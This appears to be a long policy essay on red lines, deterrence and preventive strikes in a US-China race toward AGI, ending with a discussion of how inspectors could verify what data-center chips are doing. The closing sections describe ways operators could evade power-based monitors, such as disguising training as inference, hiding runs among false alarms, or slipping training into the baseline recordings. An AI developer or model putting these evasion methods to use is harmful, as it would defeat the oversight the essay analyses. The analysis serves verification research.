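Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project because they expect it to provoke an attack that would stop it. The project's compound would be easy to see by satellite, and missiles could reach it. The project's declared purpose would make China fear both domination and a loss of control, so China would have little reason to delay an attack.

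In one outcome they describe, China doesn't sabotage the project, and the Americans keep control of an intelligence recursion but get neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. On this view, seeking a monopoly does damage even if the attempt fails, which is the best argument for paying attention to intent.

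A satellite image can show a compound but not what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to put large data centers in remote places so that an attack would not endanger a city, and a desert site would follow that advice. They also write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence are already underway. If the aim alone is intolerable, those companies have already crossed the line. If only government-owned projects are intolerable, a government can avoid the line by leaving ownership to companies.

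### Buried data centers and refused inspections

If declarations are unreliable, a rival could look for steps that only a hostile project would need to take. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about hardening data centers against attack, for instance by burying them. They estimate that burial would make construction take three to five times as long and push total costs to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. A government that accepted this expense and delay would seem to expect an attack and intend to continue anyway.

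They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. They recommend similar understandings not to fortify AI data centers, and warn that "rumors alone can spark fears".

They address secrecy less directly. They want rivals to open their data centers to inspection, so a government that refused would invite suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a refusal to negotiate the same way.

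Both signs have innocent explanations. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller classes hardening and concealment as defensive measures that discourage attacks by making them look unlikely to succeed. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A company that tightens its security might only be responding to that warning.

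The threat of sabotage also makes hardening a weaker sign of a national bid for dominance. Suppose one large AI program in 20 is such a bid, and that 80% of bids harden their data centers, compared with 30% of ordinary programs. A hardened program then has about a 12% chance of being a bid. Now suppose that fear of sabotage leads 70% of ordinary programs to harden too. The chance falls to just under 6%, barely above the 5% for all large programs.

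### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees that a race is what makes AGI dangerous. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection, she argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have come or what they intend. She starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for aggression, so its rivals respond in kind. She blames this sort of uncertainty for the crises between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

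Reaching AGI faster would shorten the uncertain period before it arrives. Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade. If the rivals' simulations roughly agreed, the governments would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps objects to treating AGI as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", and her argument does not defend a secret crash program. She assumes that governments can follow one another's test results and the scale of one another's training, and she suggests energy use as one way to check. A program like the one the Commission recommends would offer the speed she wants, but nothing in the recommendation provides for the openness her argument assumes.

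How much a faster project would reduce the risk of war depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk. If an uncertain decade carried a 3% chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 26%. Shortening it to four years would cut the total to 11%, provided the yearly risk stayed the same. If racing raised the yearly risk above roughly 7%, the four years would be more dangerous than the decade.

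Brundage gives reasons to expect an increase. He argues that competition leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He and Kreps also disagree about how much time there is to save. In 2025, she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while he expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then favors his estimate, which leaves a shorter uncertain period to cut.

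Kreps admits that openness is the hard part, since a state that reveals its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. Her approach still improves on a red line based on declared aims, because governments would judge one another by what they could observe. She also points out that private companies lead AI development, and their schedules may not match their governments' wishes. A rival could mistake a company's decision for national policy.

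### Telling a national bid from a large company

American politicians have made declared aims even harder to interpret. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a four-member team for coordinating AI policy, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Its name follows his order a few days earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

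A real bid for AGI might never be declared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals. Leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a similar lack of publications today would be much weaker evidence of a secret project.

Ownership is a poor guide too. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejects the Manhattan Project comparison because today's AI came out of private search and advertising businesses. The American government seems content with private development. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praises working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If one of those companies built superintelligence,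 Washington could buy access to it or take control of it afterwards, without having run a project that a rival could point to.

The United States may not have a settled intention for spies to discover. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND has advised it to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence while preserving its ability to secure a geopolitical advantage. A government that followed this advice would be preparing to seek that advantage without having decided to do so.

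The table compares four possible signs of a national bid.

| Sign | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission | Typical leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled chips | Priority orders for AI suppliers | Federal and cloud computing for science | Large private clusters, which also serve customers |
| Secrecy | Not specified | Classification rules, but a public list of projects | Trade secrets and unreleased models |
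| Military command | The defense secretary sets supply priorities | The Department of Energy leads | None, though it may have defense contracts |
| Stated aim | American leadership in AGI | "Global technology dominance" | Often AGI or superintelligence |

Each of the three shows some but not all of the signs. Military command would be a better sign of a national bid than a stated aim is, but an army can also run an AI program for logistics or translation.

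The most useful signs would be costly for an ordinary company to imitate. A company that took most of its chips away from paying customers for a year would lose a great deal of money, so it would need an unusual reason to do it. If 70% of national bids and only 5% of ordinary programs did this, the sign alone would raise the chance that a program is a national bid from the 5% assumed earlier to 42%. That would justify demanding an explanation but not attacking, since the program would still more likely than not be an ordinary one.

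Governments could also use a broken rule as the trigger and infer intent from it. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, lets members presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits is seeking superintelligence. Beijing would then have to find out whether an American developer had exceeded the limit, rather than decide whether the Commission spoke for Washington or what Trump meant by dominance. The developer could avoid suspicion by staying below the limit.

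## The proposal to stop China from reaching AGI first

A government might also act because of how far ahead its rival is, whatever the rival is building or intends. The closest thing so far to an American proposal for such a "relative lead" trigger is *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks Washington to prepare for China taking the lead.

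### What Stokes asked for

Stokes assumes a world in which AGI exists or is about to, without predicting that it will, and asks what the United States and China would do. One of his nine recommendations is that the U.S. government run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

The United States was months ahead in the most advanced models when Stokes wrote, but he thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps building on its strength in robotics, and come close to AGI or reach it first. In that case, he thinks Washington should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and, at the extreme, military strikes on the data centers behind the Chinese system, possibly before China finishes it. Officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes also suggests preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology,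 though he notes that American intelligence agencies haven't been organized to gather technological secrets for decades.

Press coverage made the proposal sound more settled than it was. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, at least described the report as a call for drills, whereas Guancha said in its headline that an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centers. An exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, but Chinese officials would have good reason to care about its results, because an exercise on "when" to intervene is an attempt to identify a red line.

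Stokes doesn't say what evidence would be enough. CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for advanced systems. At an online event in September, Stokes said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to the work of an earlier generation of officials, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and reasoned from the science to the policy.

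Those officials had an easier job because they knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and inspectors could weigh it. Nobody knows how much of any input is enough to produce AGI, and Stokes himself acknowledges that its arrival might be neither "discrete nor observable". The agencies would have to decide what to look for before they could decide how certain they needed to be that they had found it.

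William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called the idea of striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". He warned that such strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also objects to the trigger itself, since satellite photos of a data center can't show what its owners will do with it in two years.

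The Chinese news site Guancha reported the charge of recklessness. It added that the proposal used a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and would push technological competition toward a hot war. Its criticism isn't Beijing's official position.

### The commitment problem

Stokes's scenario is an example of an old puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is normally a settlement both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but can't guarantee it will keep the promise, because nothing will force it to once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may fight while it still has a chance, even though both states would have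 done better under the promised deal.

Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can try to compensate its rival in advance, but it can only hand over what it has now. Suppose two states split benefits worth 1 each year equally. If the declining state will get 0.1 less in each of the next four years, the rising state can cover the total loss of 0.4 from this year's half. If the declining state will get 0.4 less each year, the total loss is 1.6, more than three times the rising state's half. If the same decline were spread over decades, the rising state could compensate its rival gradually.

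Advanced AI makes the promise unusually hard to believe. Oscar Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do now that would restrain it once it had a decisive advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He does suggest that the United States could write into its AIs' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. Beijing would also have to check that the AIs Washington actually used had the rule.

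Delaney adds that a country able to crush its rival might choose not to. It would have to divert resources from its own explosive growth and give up the gains from trade, and if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived, it would put its own cities at risk. A declining state would be foolish to rely on such restraint, but it is a reason to expect a better outcome than conquest.

### When an attack would pay

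A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how much depends on the size of the expected loss. Let s₀ be a state's present share of bargaining power and s₁ the smaller share it expects to have if its rival pulls ahead. An attack costs *c* whether or not it works. With probability *w* it succeeds and preserves s₀, and otherwise the state ends up with s₁ anyway. Attacking is therefore worth

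w × s₀ + (1 − w) × s₁ − c

and waiting is worth s₁. The attack pays when

w(s₀ − s₁) > c

The table gives the cost at which an attack stops paying, on a scale where 1 is everything the two states are bargaining over.

| Chance of success | Share would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 | Share would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

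If attacking itself lowers a state's payoff by 0.15, a state facing the smaller fall should not attack even if success is certain. A state facing the larger fall should attack once its chance of success exceeds 37.5%. The rival may be doing the same thing in both cases, because the difference lies in the attacker's forecast of where it will end up, which the rival can't see.

The risk of nuclear war can easily dominate the calculation. Suppose a government regards nuclear war as five times as bad as losing everything else at stake. A 5% chance of war then adds 0.25 to the expected harm of an attack, which rules out attacking at even odds of success in both columns. But a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might consider nuclear war only twice as bad as losing everything else. The same 5% chance would then add 0.10, and an attack with even odds and the larger fall would still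 be worthwhile if its other harms came to less than 0.10.

The model also assumes that a successful attack preserves the old share permanently, but Abecassis expected sabotage only to delay a project. If the attack preserved the share for only a fifth of the period that matters, preventing the larger fall would justify a cost of at most 0.04 at even odds of success, instead of 0.20.

Sabotage suits a trigger based on a rival's lead better than it suits most other triggers, because a delay can change who reaches AGI first. If China were three months ahead, a six-month delay would put it three months behind, and the United States might then reach AGI first. If the fear is that an AI will escape control, a six-month delay only postpones the danger, unless researchers use the time to make the AI safer. China could also respond to sabotage by delaying American projects.

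### How much a state would lose by coming second

Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined major power. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, and the enormous American advantage has not persuaded it to give them up.

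By the same reasoning, a country that grew vastly richer through AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon likens conflict in the nuclear age to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. Earlier wars were more like wrestling matches, which the bigger side usually won. He concludes that neither sudden wonder weapons nor a shift in the global balance of power is likely enough to justify preemptive attacks.

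If he is right, s₁ does not come close to 0.1 for the United States or China. He accepts that AGI could help a state take less vital territory, and his example is China disabling American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious loss for Washington, but closer to the first column of the table than to the second.

Stokes, at CNAS, reaches a compatible view for different reasons. He argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to apply it to tasks that produce wealth, power or influence, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work. He also describes Chinese AI policy as a messy mix in which AGI is a rising priority but not the main goal. Both points weaken the case for the strikes he wants officials to consider. If China still had years of work to do after reaching AGI, the United States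 could use that time to catch up.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr also expects a slow shift. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and little in others. Even where AIs make discoveries, people will need years to validate them and build the factories. No single moment would then give one country absolute hegemony, and a state that was slightly behind would always have a better option than starting a war.

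Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, which weakens all this reassurance. According to Mazarr, American officials currently assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts do not see a profound disadvantage approaching. A surprise breakthrough of the kind Stokes imagines would cast doubt on both assumptions within weeks, long before anyone knew whether Fearon was right.

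### The leader as the attacker

The most direct study of the question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked out which variables push states toward preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. There are four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
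- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The first three correspond to s₀ − s₁, *w* and *c* in the model. The fourth affects how bad s₁ looks, since a state fears a given loss of power more if it expects its rival to turn against it.

Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 430* that the researchers found attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark argued that advisers who explain to government leaders how powerful AI may become would prepare them for it, but would also give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely.

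Burdette and Demelash estimated that the probability of war is low, but found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. The state that is behind has the stronger motive to attack, but the second conclusion still makes sense in the model if AGI makes its owner better at attacking and at defending itself afterwards, which raises *w* and lowers *c*.

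This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the threat comes mainly from states that fear being left behind. It also changes how the CNAS recommendation looks to Beijing. Stokes illustrates it with a China that gets ahead, but he recommends an exercise on stopping China "from developing AGI", which could equally cover a China that was catching up. One of his four phases is a world in which one state has AGI and the other doesn't. If Washington might attack China either for leading or for closing the gap, no position in the race would be safe for China, and it could hold back only by staying behind indefinitely.

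Delaney's forecast for IAPS sounds more alarming than RAND's because it covers more than war. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance of all three. Most ways to cause such a delay fall short of war, and he thinks China would be far more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles, so his forecast and RAND's low odds of war could both be right.

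### How many months ahead

Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme, because that depends on how far ahead American AI is. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose much.

But someone has to measure the gap. At the time of the CNAS report, Epoch AI estimated that the United States led by months, in line with the six months that Wildeford and Delaney had assumed earlier. If China had announced that it would not tolerate an American lead of more than a year, officials in both countries would have needed to know what counted as a one-year lead.

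The obvious way to measure the lead is by how long ago the leader's AI was as good as the follower's is now. This can understate a growing lead. For example, if the United States starts six months ahead and doubles its pace to two months of ordinary progress every month, while China continues at one, then after a year American AI has advanced by 24 months of ordinary progress and China's by 12. The lead has tripled, from six months of ordinary progress to 18. Yet the United States passed China's new level only nine months before, so the lead is still under the limit when measured by the calendar, though well over it in ordinary progress.

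Both measures rely on models that outsiders can test. A country whose companies release models quickly will look more advanced than one whose companies use their best models internally for months first. If the second country's companies later released everything at once, the estimated gap could jump even if neither country's capabilities had changed.

The number of months also leaves out what a country can do with its models. Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might not be competitive even with identical models. If a Chinese spy stole the best American model, China would close the gap on every test but might still be able to run far fewer copies. Stokes, on the other hand, worries about Chinese robotics, which a comparison of language models wouldn't measure.

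Even if the lead could be measured perfectly, a Chinese setback could put the United States over China's line. If a Chinese company lost three months to a failed training run, an American lead of ten months would grow to 13. To get back under the limit, American companies would have to pause or help Chinese companies catch up. The follower could exploit this by slowing down on purpose or hiding its best work, then demanding that the leader stop. A limit on the lead therefore gives the follower some reason to look weak, which is the opposite of the incentive in most deterrence.

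The leader can also take advantage by using salami tactics, which are easy when no particular week of progress matters. Delaney expects that the United States could expand its data centers and training runs so gradually that China would never see a clear moment to intervene. He thinks an undeclared line might still have some effect, much as Russian pilots are wary of NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get them shot down.

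### Races on paper and around a table

Stokes recommends an exercise because nobody has fought over AGI. Researchers already study such races with mathematical and role-playing games. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other.

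Invented payoffs make the logic easier to see. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from restraint. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 4 by both holding back.

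RAND's model then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising. Repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, because each can punish the other's betrayal in the next round. The threat of punishment is weaker in a race that one side might win outright, because the winner would not face another round.

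In the game shown in the table, a red line would give China no reason to hold back, because China would face sabotage either way. For a line to work, unprovoked sabotage has to carry a penalty. If a country that sabotaged a restrained rival lost 2 points to retaliation and isolation, it would get 3 instead of 5. Restraint would then be the best response to restraint, though sabotage would still be the best response to sabotage. Each country would want to hold back as long as it was confident that the other was doing so, so the outcome would again depend on what each can observe.

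Players in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI, behaved much as the model predicts. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that espionage and cyberwarfare were widespread and that players found cooperation hard. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast that states will turn to sabotage whether or not they have a doctrine for it.

Such games are better at revealing options than at estimating odds. Players can't die in the wars they start, and the designers decide how often an operation succeeds and how much the attacker loses by trying it. These are the *w* and *c* that a real government would most like to know. If the designers set the attacker's losses from sabotage low, players will use it often.

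The exercise that Stokes recommends could at least show whether American officials agree on a line. Its organizers could give several teams identical intelligence about a Chinese project and vary only the estimated lead. If one team intervened at three months and another did nothing at 18 months, Washington would have no line to communicate, and China could not be expected to infer one. If the teams agreed on a line, the government would have to decide whether to tell China, because a line kept secret may guide the officials who would order an attack but can't deter China.

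### A limit on China or a limit on everyone

A relative line addresses only the fear that a rival will dominate. MAIM is also motivated by the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. That fear calls for an absolute line, a limit that applies regardless of how the two countries compare.

Two countries running equally fast recursions could both lose control without either crossing a relative red line. But a country that built useful, well-controlled AI faster than its competitors could cross one without endangering anyone. Some country is always in front, so the front-runner can never be certain that it hasn't crossed the line.

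A relative line also does not cover allies' projects. An American policy of keeping China from getting ahead would not apply to a British laboratory that was about to lose control of a superintelligence.

An argument in Fearon's chapter leads to the same conclusion. He complains that strategists assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If that were true, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere. Racing to get AGI first would make little sense, because no safeguard could be strong enough to trust even one's own government with such powers. Fearon means this as a reason to reject the assumption. But people who accept it, as some advocates of stopping China seem to, have a reason to support a limit that covers American companies too.

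Miles Brundage draws a similar distinction in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He sees a fine but critical line between a preemptive strike and a threat of force used to uphold rules, because the threat is tied to violations of well-defined safety and security standards. His extreme examples are AI that helps spread weapons of mass destruction and projects that remove human oversight from AIs doing high-risk research. He wants a range of responses, each with a clearly specified trigger. A government accused under such a rule could at least check which standard it had violated and stop.

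An absolute line also binds the state that draws it. If the United States declared that nobody may build AGI, it would have to restrain American companies that openly say they are trying to build it. It would also have to choose a trigger that someone can check.

An absolute line would not remove the fear of falling behind either. A country could build a long lead while staying under the limit, and its rival might still be tempted to attack. Mazarr would address that fear separately, by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their societies more resilient. He admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. His plan also includes dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would alarm a rival.

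Mueller lists rewards, such as agreements to share technology, among the ways to avert an attack, because they make the status quo more attractive than war. A leader could offer its rival access to certain models once the gap between them passed an agreed size. The rival would then have less to fear from a widening gap, and the leader could comply without halting its own progress. Stokes's report, by contrast, recommends ensuring that American technology doesn't aid China's AI development at all.

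## Data centers that serve the public and also train AI

Hartung objected to striking data centers because satellite photographs can't show what the owners will do with them in two years. The photographs don't show what the chips are doing now either, and many large sites use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models. A government that wanted to tolerate ordinary AI development and threaten only destabilizing projects would have to tell the two apart inside the same buildings.

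### A campus in Indiana

One well-documented example is a campus of 18 buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in October 2026 the campus's computers could draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The chips were equivalent to about 818,000 H100s, and the site had cost about $39 billion. In late November it ranked second in power and third in computing capacity among the sites Epoch AI tracks.

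The chips are mostly Amazon's own Trainium2. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana, which is consistent with the seven buildings finished by then. Epoch AI gives no later count, but at the same ratio of chips to computing power, the first 16 buildings would hold about 1.1 million chips.

Anyone with satellite images and permit filings can follow the construction. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and uses each building's roof and generators to judge when it starts operating. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the real capacity could easily be 750 or 1,400 megawatts. Sites typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity.

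Much less is public about how Anthropic uses the chips. Amazon says that Project Rainier, the group of sites that includes New Carlisle, both trains and runs Anthropic's Claude models. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips were used for inference, which means running a finished model. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused during the day, when customers needed more computing power, a schedule that satellite images would not have revealed.

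### Three invented months

Suppose that the work at New Carlisle changed as follows. The figures are invented, and nothing suggests that Anthropic plans this.

| Share of the site's computing | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 85% | 45% | 85% |
| Training | 10%, mostly in the evenings | 50%, day and night | 10%, in small experiments |
| Models working on Anthropic's own research | 5%, directed by staff | 5%, directed by staff | 5%, directed by AIs |

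The activity in April resembles what Albergotti described, and most people would call it ordinary business. But if the evening training used 30% of the chips for eight hours, it would exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations on the first night.

In May, Anthropic trains a new model with about 4×10^26 operations. The buildings look the same from above as they did before the training began. Customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits, but a surge of new users would have the same effect. Anthropic could avoid the slowdown by moving customers to another data center, such as Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. A rival watching only the buildings that Anthropic owns would miss both the training site and Colossus 1.

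In June the large training run ends, and the new model begins directing the research. Chan and colleagues' figures indicate the scale. If New Carlisle could produce 10 trillion tokens a day, as they estimate for OpenAI, 5% of its capacity would yield 500 billion. At 500,000 tokens for a working day's research task, that is a million working days of research every day, about what *Superintelligence Strategy* projects for 10,000 very fast AI researchers. This work would need about 50 megawatts, compared with the ordinary difference of about 200 megawatts between running the site at 60% and at 80% of capacity.

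A red line against the recursion is meant to catch the change in June, when AIs start choosing the experiments. From outside, June looks like April, with the same division between training and inference. A rival would need a source inside Anthropic, or access to its records, to learn of the change.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI. Their paper argues against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, then a race invites war, makes loss of control more likely and endangers democracy in the winning country. Each side would therefore prefer that neither built it, and would race only if it expected the other to.

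Such an agreement can survive imperfect checks. In the payoffs they use as an illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is holding back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The result depends heavily on how tempting it is to race alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% sure of its rival.

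The claim about distinguishability draws on research by Vaynman and Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think superintelligence is different because developing it would take the largest data centers, which other countries could easily observe, and because nothing in the economy would depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. In a footnote, they allow that training spread across many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, could change this.

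Writing for MIRI four months later, Abecassis took nearly the opposite view and argued that general progress in models brings automated research closer whether or not a company aims for it.

New Carlisle supports Katzke and Futerman on size, since nobody could hide a gigawatt campus. But it counts against them on integration, because one of the world's largest data centers also serves consumers. Their claim works best for May, when a training run takes up half the site. Abecassis's claim fits June better, because the model that Anthropic trained in May to serve its customers now runs its research, and there was never a separate project for a rival to find.

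Governments could make the distinction easier to see by requiring companies to train AI and serve customers in different places. Katzke and Futerman suggest a limited version, in which countries keep superintelligence training away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors don't see military secrets. If training also had to be kept away from the chips that serve customers, the New Carlisle data center could no longer train in the evening. That training made up 10% of its computing in April, so the rule would idle roughly $4 billion worth of equipment. The rule would expose what happened in May, but AIs could still do June's research in the building reserved for customers.

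### Declared uses and power meters

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the operator of a data center would declare what its chips are doing, and foreign inspectors would check. Scher and colleagues list methods including cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. If inspectors couldn't verify how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off.

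Some monitoring methods are available now. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that data centers already have security cameras, and that inspectors could look for hidden rooms by comparing a building with its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Monitoring built into the chips is further off. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's versions, and they cite an estimate that secure ones would take two to five years to develop.

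Another method is to slow the connections between chips, which hampers training much more than inference. At New Carlisle, Amazon joins chips into units of 64 with very fast links and connects the units through a separate network. If inspectors throttled that network, a single unit, roughly equal to 38 H100s, would need about ten months to perform 10^24 operations on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The unit could still serve customers or run AI systems that do research, provided the model fitted on its 64 chips.

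Electrical measurements can distinguish training from inference, at least on a small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the model was updated. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best version of the detector still detected at least 98% of the disguised training recordings.

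Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested more directly whether a chip was doing its declared work. He recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and had a monitor raise an alarm when the current stopped looking like those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1.1 million chips would produce 125,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once, but a company could then hide small experiments among the false alarms.

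A more worrying weakness of the method is that an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether, and no alarm signaled a problem.

A meter on a whole site's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs. The most effective disguise the researchers found hid 13% of runs for a full day, but it needed 93% more computing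 to train an equally good model.

The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, and their main simulations gave one job 90% of the computing power. May's training run would stand out less because it would use only half of New Carlisle's computing power. Some harmless work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also follows a pattern similar to training.

These tools might detect what happened in May if Anthropic let foreign inspectors install them. They wouldn't help a rival without such an agreement, because satellites and spies can't replace a meter on the cable.

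### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the test even for May, because the model spends most of this training attempting tasks, which is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that these attempts took 84% of the processing time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model, and more than 95% when the models could write longer answers.

Companies often use the same software to generate these attempts as to serve customers, according to Gholipour and colleagues (2026) in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. A company could generate the attempts in New Carlisle, Indiana, and update the model in another state, so the New Carlisle site would only run inference. But the model changes after every round of reinforcement learning, whereas a company can serve customers with the same version for weeks. Inspectors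 could therefore check whether new versions kept arriving, which would require access to the model files or at least a reliable record of them.

Data centers run finished models in the same way whether the models are serving customers or doing AI research. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a model answering questions about sports produces much the same chip activity as one answering questions about cybersecurity. They see this as an advantage, since inspectors could approve a type of work without reading sensitive data. But it also means that chip activity from customers asking for recipes could look like activity from models doing AI research.

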